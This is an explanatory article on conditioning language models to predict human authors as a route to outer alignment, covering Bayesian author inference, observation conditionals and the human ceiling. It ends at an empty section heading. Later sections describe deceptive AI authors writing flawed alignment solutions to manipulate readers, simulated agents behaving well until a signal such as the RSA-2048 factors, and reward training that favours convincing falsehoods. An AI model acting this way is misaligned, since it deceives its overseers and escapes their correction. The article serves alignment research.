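# Conditioning a Language Model to Predict Humans as a Route to Outer Alignment

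## What it means to condition a model on a human

Conditioning a language model to predict humans is a proposed way of building a safe AI assistant. A language model takes some text and predicts what text comes next. Developers would set up the model to predict what a particular person or group would say, and the assistant would give that prediction as its answer. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. It responds to a problem with the more obvious method of writing down a goal and building a system to pursue it. Written goals leave things out, so a capable system can satisfy the wording and still do damage that the wording doesn't rule out. Human behaviour already reflects much of what written goals omit. For example, a good prediction of a careful doctor's answer includes the doctor's caution without anyone having to define caution.

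*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops the proposal at length. Its basic advice is to have the model predict the most useful things humans might write, and to avoid having it predict an AI, which may be unsafe. The reference human is the person or group whose behaviour the model predicts. Candidates include AI safety researchers at work, a demonstrator whose actions a system records, one trusted person with a lot of time to think, people who have given long interviews, a sample of the public or a chosen panel, and the helpful characters that current assistants already play.

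### Predicting text means inferring its author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) represents a language model as a conditional distribution p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}), where each x is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives p(continuation | text). Pretraining adjusts the model on an enormous body of text so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. A model that has had no further training is a base model. It is one kind of predictive model, a model that outputs a probability distribution over what would be observed next, given what has been observed.

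Although this definition doesn't mention people, people wrote most of the text, so knowing who wrote the first half of a page helps a great deal in guessing the second half. Andreas gives the example "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that". Grammar and general knowledge aren't enough to continue this sentence well, because a good continuation depends on what else someone with that odd belief would probably believe. The writer's circumstances matter too, since the same person writes differently to an employer than in a diary. Hubinger and colleagues therefore find it implausible that a capable model could represent only an author. They expect it to represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and the rest of the world more coarsely.

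Andreas showed the effect with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten propositions by a single author and had no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believed everything, close to the equal thirds in the original articles. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time. The network learned the author types without labels because they helped it predict the text.

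The toy case shows only that the mechanism is possible, because real authors do not fall into three distinct types. Andreas also describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues on natural text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether ratings were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. The network had learned to represent a small part of the reviewer's state of mind without being given labels for it.

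Larger models represent whole characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. The paper uses "persona" to mean any such character, real or fictional, whose behaviour a language model can reproduce.

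### Conditioning as inference over hidden authors

Conditioning means restricting a predictive model to the cases that fit given evidence. Developers usually do this by putting the evidence in a prompt. They can also fine-tune a base model, which means training it further on chosen examples or on a reward.

Suppose that the training text contains many answers to medical questions, that careful doctors wrote 20% of them, and that people who were guessing wrote the other 80%. The prompt contains the opening of an answer, and this opening gives a dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Half of the doctors' answers have that feature, against 2% of the guessers' answers. By Bayes' rule, the share of doctors among the answers that fit is

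p(doctor | feature) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.100 / 0.116 ≈ 0.86.

An ideal predictor then continues the text as a mixture, 86% doctor and 14% guesser. If 90% of doctors and 10% of guessers would go on to ask about kidney disease, the chance that this question appears in the continuation is about 79%. Without the dose as evidence, it would have been 26%. The dose raises the chance by making a careful author more likely, even though the prompt contains no instruction to be careful.

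Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the general formula. They write "concept" for whatever hidden thing holds a document together, and an author is one example. For a list of possible authors it reads

p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(continuation | author, prompt) × p(author | prompt),

with the sum running over authors. Their proof concerns a simplified world in which each document comes from one hidden concept. As the number of examples in a prompt grows, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks exponentially, provided the concepts differ enough for the examples to tell them apart. The medical case behaves the same way. The dose is 25 times as common among doctors as among guessers, so a second, independent feature of equal strength multiplies the odds by 25 again, and the share of doctors rises from 86% to 99.4%.

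The proof also assumes that the right concept is among those that produced the training text. This matters for the proposal because conditioning moves weight among authors that the model can already represent. If the desired reference human is not among them, the weight goes to the most similar author the model can represent.

The most direct evidence that real models maintain Bayesian probabilities of this kind is recent. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters from hidden Markov models, which are small machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. Predicting such a string as well as possible requires an updated probability for each hidden state, like the 86-to-14 split above. Across 40 machines, a linear readout of the language models' activations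 recovered those probabilities with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Overwriting the probabilities in the activations with unrelated values made the models' predictions much worse, so the models were using them. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) earlier found the same structure in transformers trained on next-token prediction.

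This is good evidence that training on next-token prediction produces something like belief updating, but the experiments were much simpler than the examples of doctors and guessers. The strings used two or three letters. The main model needed 5,000 to 10,000 symbols before its predictions settled, and the researchers had chosen machines that the language models could predict well. Even then, the main model was typically about as accurate as a rule that looks back only three to five letters. For a short prompt about a person, it is best to treat Bayes' rule as an ideal that a strong predictor approaches.

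### A label is evidence

A prompt can state that a doctor wrote the text but cannot make that true. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional, meaning that it constrains what is observed, such as a text with a certain date and author line, rather than what is true in the world. Their example is a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts the camera's pictures can be conditioned on the camera showing a diamond, but a thief could satisfy that condition by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. A language model's "camera" is the whole process by which text gets written, collected and filtered into the training data, and a prompt can fix only what appears at the end of that process.

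The words "written by a doctor" enter Bayes' rule just as the dose did, and how strongly they indicate a doctor depends on how often guessers use them. If half of the doctors and 2% of the guessers label their answers this way, doctors again wrote 86% of the labelled answers. If 20% of the guessers use the label, doctors wrote only 38%. Better evidence of provenance, such as the source's web address, is harder to fake, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it is still an observation that someone could fake or mislabel.

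Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, show that a label can change a model's answers even if it names no real source. For most of pretraining, they placed each document's web domain before its text. Afterwards they put web addresses before test questions. On a test of common-sense knowledge, one such model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of an image board known for offensive posts. An invented quiz site address also raised the score, by about 6 points over no address. It could only have worked because it resembled names in the training data. A model with ordinary pretraining gained almost nothing on average from similar made-up addresses, which suggests that a label must appear in a consistent place in the training text before it has much effect.

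Role labels in prompts to current assistants have mixed effects. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, on eight models with and without the role. With the role, scores for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in four Qwen models and by about 8 in GPT-5.4, but barely changed in Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compliance with checkable instructions, such as using no commas, fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. In one case, a model assigned the cardiologist role wrote a more in-depth guideline on heart failure but included a fabricated reference, although the average change in unsupported specifics was small. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks. Expert labels mostly helped or made no significant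 difference, while irrelevant details about the persona lowered scores by up to almost 30 points. One would expect this sensitivity if every word of a description counts as evidence about the author. Most of these models have had substantial training after pretraining, so these results are better evidence about how labels work in practice than about pure prediction.

### Outer and inner alignment

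Outer alignment is the question of whether a system's intended goal would be good if the system had it. In this proposal, the question is whether predicting these particular humans is the right goal, so a prompt that picks out quacks is an outer alignment failure. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a system with the intended goal, which here means a system that really is a predictor. A model that has its own aims and predicts text well only during training is an inner alignment failure.

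The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" originally had narrower meanings. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained outer alignment as the match between human goals and the loss function, the score that training pushes down, and inner alignment as the match between the loss function and the objective that the trained model pursues. He gave the example of a model that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. The model may have learned to reach the exit or to reach the arrow. Its behaviour in training is the same either way, so finding out which it learned requires a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

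Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" loosely in their work on predictive models, and say so. Their exact terms are training goal alignment, which is whether the intended kind of model would be safe, and training rationale alignment, which is whether there is good reason to expect training to produce that kind of model. The looser usage suits the subject because a pure predictor need not have an objective of the kind the original definitions assume.

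### The core argument and its premises

The case for safety is short. Let H be the reference human.

1. A good predictor of H does what H would do.
2. H would not do catastrophic things.
3. So an assistant that acts on the prediction is about as safe as H.

Call the opening claim the prediction premise and the claim about H the conduct premise.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version of this argument for imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded actions. The conduct premise looks strong for human extinction, the risk they address. No human has ever caused it, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of any human. They also answer six published objections. Their conclusion covers only extinction, and an assistant can do a lot of harm without causing it.

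We can make "about as safe" more precise. Suppose that, in every situation, the predictor's probability for any set of actions differs from H's by at most ε. Over n decisions, the chance of a catastrophe is then at most H's chance plus nε. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a hundred decisions add at most 1 percentage point, but by ten thousand decisions the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The assumption is also hard to meet in every situation, because pretraining rewards average accuracy over the training text, and a model can have very good average accuracy while predicting badly in situations the text hardly covers.

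| Failure | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| The prompt selects another author, such as an impostor, a fictional character or an AI | Prediction premise |
| The simulated H differs from the real one | Prediction premise |
| Training yields a system that is not a predictor | Prediction premise |
| H behaves badly under strange or extreme conditions | Conduct premise |
| Small departures from H add up over many decisions | The step from the premises to the conclusion |

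The fidelity of a simulated person or group is how closely it matches the real one on a stated measure. A simulation can have high fidelity on one measure, such as survey answers, and low fidelity on another, such as behaviour under pressure.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) challenges the prediction premise. People plan, so a system that learns to reproduce their decisions will probably learn to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as they do. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Krueger expects such a planner to acquire dangerous intermediate goals. Cohen and Hutter count this among the six objections and reject it. The risk depends largely on whether the training data include situations in which a limited and an unlimited planner would act differently. If they do, training penalises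 the wrong planner. If they do not, training cannot distinguish the two, just as it could not distinguish the arrow from the exit in the small mazes.

A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* questions the conduct premise, worrying that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. An assistant's circumstances are unusual for a human. No doctor has answered a million patients at once, and a doctor's decent record in an ordinary clinic is weak evidence of how they would act with that much influence.

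Predicting humans also limits how useful the model can be, because a prediction of humans cannot exceed the human ceiling, which is the most that any conceivable person or group of people could achieve. The ceiling for a particular H is lower. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano observes that robots already perform movements that would be very hard for a person at the controls, and suggests imitating a human who has an AI's help. His worry in *How common is imitation?* (2016) is that imitation may stop working as it is scaled up, so that developers replace it or add something to it. They are likely to add optimisation, which changes the safety argument.

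### Actions, approval and learned rewards

Three ways of using human judgement can produce similar outward behaviour. For example, a patient might ask an assistant about a persistent headache, where H is a particular doctor.

The model predicts the doctor's action by drawing an answer from p(answer | question, H), so more probable answers come up more often. If the prediction is good, the assistant gives only answers that the doctor might have given, and the core argument applies unchanged.

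A system that predicts the doctor's approval considers many answers, estimates how the doctor would rate each one, and gives the answer with the highest expected rating. Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* defines the procedure this way, using the ratings an overseer would give after considering each action at length. The chosen answer can be better than anything the doctor would have thought of, but it can also rank first only because the system overestimated its rating. Suppose the search covers 1,000 harmful answers, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of an error large enough to put it at the top. The chance that a harmful answer ranks first is then about 63%. Predicting the doctor's own answer doesn't involve searching for the highest rating, so it doesn't select for these errors.

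To optimise a learned reward, developers fit a reward model to human ratings and then train the assistant until its answers score well. The approval procedure above judges each action by a hypothetical rating, so it gains nothing by influencing the doctor. A system trained on reward over a whole conversation can gain from anything that raises the score, including flattery. Optimising a predicted signal can also go wrong. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a system that always picks the action predicted to show the most happy humans on camera may pick one after which people only look happy on camera. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) says that reinforcement learning from human feedback "directly optimizes to deceive human evaluators". That is too strong as a general description, since an honest answer often earns the best rating, but the training does reward a convincing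 falsehood whenever the raters miss it.

Neither kind of maximisation can rely on the conduct premise that H would not do catastrophic things, because each may select an action that H would never have chosen but that H, or a reward model in H's place, rates highly. Developers often use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning to limit how far the model's output distribution moves from the base model's. The weaker the penalty, the further the assistant can move from prediction towards maximising reward.

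## Predicting AI safety researchers at work

In the fullest version of the proposal, the reference humans are AI safety researchers. A developer describes a situation in which they do good work, and the model predicts the paper they would write. Hubinger and colleagues use this as their running example because they think it contains the hard parts of any equally demanding task. The paper does not exist yet, so the prediction can't be checked against it, and a reader could easily miss a flaw.

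The strategy slightly predates their work. Arun Jose analysed it in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), under Hubinger's mentorship, and credited it to a writer known as Janus. Jose argues that the training text of a model like GPT-3 already contains the information that makes up an alignment researcher, and that this information only needs to be extracted. Jose also explains why a predictor might be safer than a system that pursues a goal. If a prompt calls for a lot of paperclips, a predictor describes someone buying them at a shop, because that is a likely way for a person to get them, whereas a system that maximised the number of paperclips would have no reason to stop at that many.

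Jose reduces outer alignment to two questions, whether a model that learns to predict text thereby learns about the world behind the text, and whether that world contains researchers whose work would do some good. Jose also summarises a post by Johannes Treutlein, later one of Hubinger's co-authors, on what kind of predictor developers should aim for. One of its suggestions is to score the model only on text that already exists, so that training never rewards a prediction for making itself come true. This would rule out training on human ratings.

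### What a condition can reach

Hubinger and colleagues ask how people could safely use a model that predicts observations if nobody can extract its information about the world behind them. They call the process that turns events in the world into training text a "camera". A developer cannot prompt the model for an observation that no camera would ever carry into the training data. Hubinger and colleagues mostly set this limit aside. They assume, for example, that a developer could request the view from a camera above a researcher's desk, since somebody could build that camera and add its recordings to the training data.

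A condition can still make use of things the camera never records. Suppose the developer gives the model a prompt showing a researcher starting a project and has it predict what the camera sees a year later. To predict this well, the model has to infer what the researcher did in between, so the developer gets the result of a year's work without anyone having done it.

Conditioning a model on a future event also changes what it infers about the past, sometimes in ways that the developer did not intend. For example, if a newspaper reports tomorrow that someone has dug up treasure in Toronto, the model should infer that the treasure was there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Evan Hubinger leaves the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he is going home to his family. The move is harder to explain given that he grew up in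 the Bay Area, so a model with that information may infer a larger change to the world, such as an earthquake.

A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues doubted that a model would literally reason backwards to hidden causes. The reply was that such terms are "just conceptual handles".

### Getting a serious document

A title alone is weak evidence about what follows it. Hubinger and colleagues gave the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, then gave general advice about defining a system's goals. This prediction is sensible because a document with that title probably would not contain a solution. When the researchers put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation),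 the model wrote the introduction to a report that "presents a full solution" and described what its chapters would cover.

This evidence is anecdotal and comes from an old model. The authors tried each prompt only once, and the model had already been trained on human feedback. The ARC label did not seem to work on its base model. The new introduction contains a claim to a solution but no solution, so the label changed the kind of document the model wrote but did not show whether the model could do the research. The paper once had a similar example with a future date in place of the ARC label, but the authors removed it when further tests convinced them that the effect was not clearly real.

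Jokes are another obstacle, because a title like "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could belong to a real book or to an April Fools' Day post. The authors propose adding observations to the prompt until only the real book fits them. The prompt could show the post still online on several dates other than 1 April, along with technical analysis from other sources, news coverage and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers.

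An invented example shows how far this gets. Suppose that the model considers three explanations for the title. For every genuine textbook it expects 10,000 jokes and 0.1 careful hoaxes, meaning deceptions by someone able to arrange any evidence the developer asks for. Half of the genuine textbooks have signed endorsements, against 1 in 2,000 jokes. Half also have independent technical analysis, and half have serious news coverage, against 1 in 200 jokes for each. A careful hoax always has all of them. If the observations are independent given the explanation, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

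| Evidence in the prompt | Genuine | Joke | Careful hoax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.001% |
| + signed endorsements | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| + technical analysis | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| + news coverage | 56% | 0.1% | 44% |

The first two additions work very well because jokes rarely come with such evidence. The last one makes a genuine textbook less likely, because few jokes remain to exclude by then and news coverage fits a hoax better than a real book. The authors consider fiction a minor problem that more observations should solve, and the example supports this. But more observations do not help against an author who would have produced them anyway, and a powerful AI is the most worrying such author.

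### A researcher today or a researcher in 2050

A developer might ask the model for a post dated 2050 from the Alignment Forum, a website for this research, hoping to get decades of progress at once. This works only if the model predicts what will be written in 2050. It could instead predict what someone today would write under a false date. A model trained only on past text might well assign a higher probability to a false date than to a text from the future.

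Hubinger and colleagues think that the models of their time treated text about the future as fiction. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when the prompt told it to write from a future date. They also asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its answers were inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues draw only a weak conclusion about GPT-3.5 from this evidence.

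They suggest two ways to train a model that does predict the future. Developers could present the training text in date order, so that the model always has to predict text later than anything it has seen. But nearly all of these predictions would be only a short time ahead, and skill at predicting the next minute may not extend to the next decade. Developers could also mark every training document with its date and web address, then prompt the model with a future date and a reliable site.

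Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed a refinement of these labels. Developers would insert them at random points in the text, with the date and address in random order. Anyone could then open a label in the middle of a generated document and let the model fill it in. The model's prediction of the text's date and source would directly test whether a condition has worked. This test would be of little use unless the labels were honest, so the authors want developers to commit to genuine labels in the training data and to make that commitment obvious to the model. A false label in a prompt does no harm as long as no false label enters training. The experiments of Gao and colleagues with web addresses suggest that models can learn to use such labels, though they concerned kinds of website and not future dates.

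The alternative is to ask for a counterfactual present in which unusually good research appears now. This avoids the most dangerous feature of the future, the possible abundance of powerful AIs. It also limits the request to what somebody alive today could plausibly write, however capable the model is. Because a complete solution would be very surprising today, the model may infer an unlikely explanation for it. That explanation might be fairly harmless, such as research being further along in this imagined world. Developers could also remove training text that makes the condition look implausible, but then the model might learn to predict the filter. Hubinger and colleagues do not say whether present or future is better, and their reasons support that caution, since a future date makes good research less surprising but dangerous authors more common.

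### Many short predictions

Predicting a longer period gives the predicted researchers more time to think, but it also leaves more time for something to go wrong in the predicted world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider dividing a problem into parts and running many short predictions in parallel. For example, ten predictions might each cover a month's work on a separate question, instead of one prediction covering ten months' work on all ten.

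A developer can't paste the output of one run into the next, because the new prompt would then describe a year of research appearing overnight, which is much less likely than the same research taking a year. Keeping runs separate rules out most schemes that build a long chain of thought by feeding a model its own answers. It also rules out problems in which each step depends on the one before, as is the case in much research.

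Risk also builds up across runs. If each run independently has a probability p of predicting a dangerous author, the chance of at least one such prediction in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, this is about 18% after 200 runs. But if the model's predictions already reflect whether dangerous authors are likely, and only the developer is unsure, then either all runs are safe or all are unsafe, and extra runs add no risk. A developer would struggle to tell which situation applies. A majority vote over similar runs helps only if producing or reading a single bad output is not already a disaster.

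The model might also help choose its own conditions. Human researchers making progress on how to condition predictive models would be less surprising than their fully solving alignment, so asking the model to predict that progress is safer. A developer could start there and use the answer to write better prompts. The predicted researchers might report that they know of no safe way to condition such models. The authors warn that a lab that had used up its lead building the model, hoping for a better answer, would then have wasted that lead.

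### Failures that spoil the answer

Hubinger and colleagues list several problems that they consider unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. One is that if the text given to the model would be very unusual as a real document, the model may assign a higher probability to someone having written it as a prompt. It may then produce a longer prompt instead of an answer. Fine-tuning does not avoid this, because somebody still has to type a question into the finished model. The prediction might be right, since collections of prompts exist and could be in the training data.

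A developer could try to hide that a text is a prompt, for example by having a second model reject any prompt that looks artificial. The authors doubt that this would work, because some facts are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number formed by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone given the primes can check them by multiplication, but finding them is extraordinarily hard. A genuine text from the far future might include the primes, but a developer writing a prompt today could not supply them. The developer can omit such details and let the model fill them in, but it is hard to be sure that none have been missed. The authors place more hope in a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the text were real. They are quite uncertain whether training would produce such a model.

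A model can also end up predicting itself, because it writes one token at a time and reads back what it has written. If it recognises the earlier tokens as its own, it can correctly predict that it will write whatever it then writes, so accuracy no longer constrains the answer. The danger is greater if the model is better at recognising its own text than at writing text that passes for human. The authors expect this will usually be so, again because checking tends to be easier than producing.

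The main argument for calling both problems minor is that they would make a model useless as well as unpredictable, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them. These incentives do not guarantee that a fix for everyday questions would also work for a prompt about a research breakthrough in 2050.

Errors in the condition cause similar trouble. If a video in the prompt slightly violates the laws of physics, the model may infer that the video is animated. One remedy is to replace the video with a second model's report about it, for instance that it contains a dog. The first model can then fill in a consistent video.

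The predicted people might also realize that they are in a simulation. Suppose a company makes its decisions by having a model predict interviews with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The questions might make it obvious to the predicted Gates that someone is using his answers to run a company, and he might conclude that he is being simulated. Many real people believe that they live in a simulation and behave normally, so the belief by itself does no harm, but it becomes a problem if the predicted person gets direct evidence and starts trying to influence the outside world. A developer can reduce this risk by conditioning the model on situations that could plausibly occur in real life.

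Jose describes a harder version, in which a predicted agent cares about the outside world and behaves well until it detects that someone is using its answers. The factors of RSA-2048 could serve as its signal. A developer could try to make this signal useless by writing in the prompt that the agent believes it knows the factors, but an agent with this false belief may have poor judgement about other things. There are also too many other possible signals to test for each one separately.

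### Going beyond the researchers in the training text

Imitation learning is simpler than prediction and would also limit a model to human-like behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues prefer prediction because they see no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it learned from. A predictor can describe people who do not exist. If the prompt implies that a better researcher is at work, or that the same researcher has had several more years, the most accurate prediction is research better than any in the training text.

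In a modest example they give, a model that predicts a single researcher could assume that the researcher slept well and is in a good mood. Researchers do far better work on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of best days would be valuable even though no single day exceeds what that person has already done. The model could suggest directions, design experiments and criticise arguments. Jose suggests similar uses for weaker models, such as criticising a proposal or expanding an outline into a full draft. These requests also need only a mildly unusual condition.

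The more ambitious claim, that a model can predict research no one has done, has much less support. A model can predict a brilliant researcher's work only as well as it can itself work out what that researcher would find. If it lacks this ability, it will produce text that only resembles brilliant research. A commenter on Jose's post adds that a "superhuman alignment researcher" is a very new context for the model, and thinks it hasty to assume that the model would extend human thinking to this context as a human would.

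*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a reason to take the worry seriously. It argues that learning to predict many different humans is different from being one human. As with the two planners in Krueger's objection, the difference might show only in situations that the training text does not cover, so good predictions of known researchers are limited evidence about predictions of imagined ones. The page is about what kind of mind training produces, and it does not show that predictions of new research must be poor.

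Hubinger and colleagues advise against prompting a model for better work than it can produce, because the output won't improve and a human author becomes less believable. They suggest listing conditions, each less likely than the last, measuring the quality of the output under each, and stopping where quality stops rising. Under this rule, developers shouldn't ask for a full solution to alignment until the model can write one. The rule depends on measuring quality, which is easy for code that must pass tests but hard for new alignment research.

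### The human ceiling and its costs

Even a perfect predictor of humans is limited to what humans can do. Hubinger and colleagues put this limit at roughly what any group of highly capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over a reasonable time, such as five years. If asked for anything beyond that, the model will almost certainly predict an AI, because no human could plausibly have written it. They say the method does not extend to arbitrarily capable models. They hope that the first models to transform the world will have most of their useful abilities below this limit, and that people can use those abilities to align the next, stronger models.

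The restriction also hurts performance below the ceiling. Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, and the best way to divide a problem depends on who has to solve the parts. A model that predicts a human will divide it in a way that suits a human, even where the model has different strengths. The developer could ask for a human whose abilities match the model's, but such a person would seem a lot like an AI. The predicted human could instead plan the work for an AI to carry out, but then the predicted world contains AIs, which the method is meant to avoid. The authors call this a serious problem overall.

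A smaller drawback is that the model predicts text word by word, so it has to use some of its capacity to predict which synonym or layout an author would choose, which doesn't improve the research. A prompt that specifies the format and tone leaves fewer of these details to predict. The authors expect the loss to be small in any case, because such details are easier to predict than the substance of an argument, and the model has little more to gain from them once it has learned them.

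Predicting a human also conflicts with honesty, because a predicted human says yes when a user asks whether the assistant is human. The authors note that a draft of the European Union's AI Act proposed to ban such undisclosed impersonation. They suggest predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or using a second model to rewrite the answer as though it came from an AI. Both fixes make the situation in the prompt stranger. If the model turns out not to be a pure predictor, training it to call itself human would be training it to lie.

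How soon the ceiling matters depends on how close models are to it. Machines passed it long ago in some narrow fields such as chess, where predicting a grandmaster would be a poor way to get the strongest move. It is less clear how close models are in broader work. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says that current models "aren't really superhuman yet" and that the field is still working "on easy mode". Hubinger agrees in the same article that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans. If Leike's description holds for research as a whole, a model predicting humans can still use most of its abilities. But models may already do better than people on some individual tasks, and restricting them to predicting humans would sacrifice that advantage.

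Hubinger's more recent views complicate the case for accepting that drawback. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that most current large language models seem "pretty well aligned", with some issues. Most of these are assistants that present themselves as AIs, which the 2023 paper advised against. If that approach works tolerably below the human ceiling, predicting humans offers less of an advantage there, and it offers nothing above the ceiling, where Hubinger expects the hard part of the problem. The advantage could still matter if today's assistants are less safe than they appear, which their good behaviour so far does not rule out.

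### Whether the researchers were already close

Predicting researchers helps most when those researchers were likely to succeed anyway. In the textbook example, the book was genuine with a probability of 67% when the prompt included signed endorsements and technical analysis. With the same prompt, the probability would have been 95% if genuine solutions had been ten times as common to begin with. If they had been a tenth as common, it would have been 17%, and a hoax would have been the most likely explanation. These cases differ in how close the field was to an answer, and a developer who badly needs the prediction is probably in the last one.

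Even without manipulation, a predicted success may not be useful, because conditioning on success also favours worlds in which the problem turned out to be easy. A method that works in those worlds may fail in one where the problem is hard. The less likely success was, the more of its probability comes from unusual circumstances like these. The developer had in mind ordinary researchers working undisturbed for a long time, but very few of the worlds that meet the condition may contain them.

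Hubinger and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They write that, without some way to keep dangerous AIs out of the predictions, the method works only if things were already going to work. Their reply starts from the alternative, which is to wait and hope that the research gets done. Lucassen and colleagues, whose analysis they use, assume that a malign superintelligence could fake any observation in the prompt. Let b be the probability that the model gives to such an AI already existing, and q the probability of the good event if there is none. Given an observation of the good event, the chance that it is genuine is

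(1 − b)q / ((1 − b)q + b).

If q is 20% and b is 5%, this comes to 79%, whereas waiting succeeds at most 20% of the time. If b is 50%, it falls to 17%, and conditioning gains little or nothing. So conditioning can turn a modest chance of success into a good one if the model assigns a low probability to a hidden superintelligence. The calculation assumes that the model predicts well and that a genuine text would contain something useful.

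Predicted researchers also have an easier task than real ones, since they only need to work out what to do and write it down. The paper considers a prompt in which a nuclear war has set civilisation back and some alignment researchers have survived to continue their work. The survivors might have no way to apply their results, but the people reading the prediction could.

The final reason is that the authors believe almost any approach would reveal as many problems if people examined it as closely, and they find prediction easier to reason about than most alternatives. They compare the choice to one between steel and concrete for the longest bridge ever built. Steel performs better in a computer simulation, but the simulation models steel less well than concrete. An engineer who suspects that the simulation has missed something about steel should choose concrete.

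That argument covers careful use by people who understand the method. Trying a different prompt takes very little time and compute compared with training a model, so once a strong predictor exists, other people can condition it however they like. "Conditioning a Language Model to Predict Humans as a Route to Outer Alignment" gives the example of a member of the original team who asks, out of curiosity, what their great-grandchildren will be like, or what share prices will be in the year they plan to retire. To answer either question, the model has to predict a distant future, with no precautions about who or what will be writing then.

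## When the model predicts an AI instead of a human

Hubinger and colleagues consider it much more dangerous for the model to predict AI-written text when the developer wanted human text than to predict a joke or a hoax. They came across a harmless case in text-davinci-002. Given the heading "The future of AI", the model wrote a bland essay about jobs and misuse that ended "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author right after the heading, with no essay in between, it named someone called Sophia. The model may have detected signs of machine writing in its own essay. It may also have learned that articles ending with a line naming the author are usually written by an AI. OpenAI had trained this model further after pretraining, which could have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

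The argument that predicting humans is safe depends on how humans behave, so it does not apply when the predicted author is an AI.

### Why better text points to an AI author

Suppose a developer asks a language model for the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the most likely source of such a game would have been two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift in any field where AI improves, because asking for better work then makes an AI author more likely. A larger share of AI text in the training data has a similar effect.

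For example, suppose AIs wrote 10% of the pages on a subject, and the quality the developer asks for is 20 times as common in AI pages as in human ones. AIs would then have written 69% of the pages that fit the request. If the AI share of all pages rose to 25%, their share of the pages that fit would rise to 87%.

An ordinary AI author may only make the answer dull or wrong. The catastrophic case is a deceptive AI, one that hides its own aims. Suppose a developer asks for a full solution to the alignment problem dated a year from now. Humans are unlikely to have found one by then, so the model may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written a false solution to manipulate its readers. The AI would only have to publish something that misleads people when a predictor shows it to them in advance. This can happen even if the training text contains no examples of such an AI, as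 long as the model gives the idea some probability, which an ambitious request then raises.

A model of ordinary ability could still produce harmful output when it predicts a hostile superintelligence, even if it can't work out what a superintelligence would write or what a brilliant researcher would find. This is because it takes much less skill to write a convincing paper with a hidden flaw than a correct one. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries their best to do what a hostile superintelligence would do. Trusting this person's advice would be unwise, even though they have only human abilities.

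### The least likely request that is still safe

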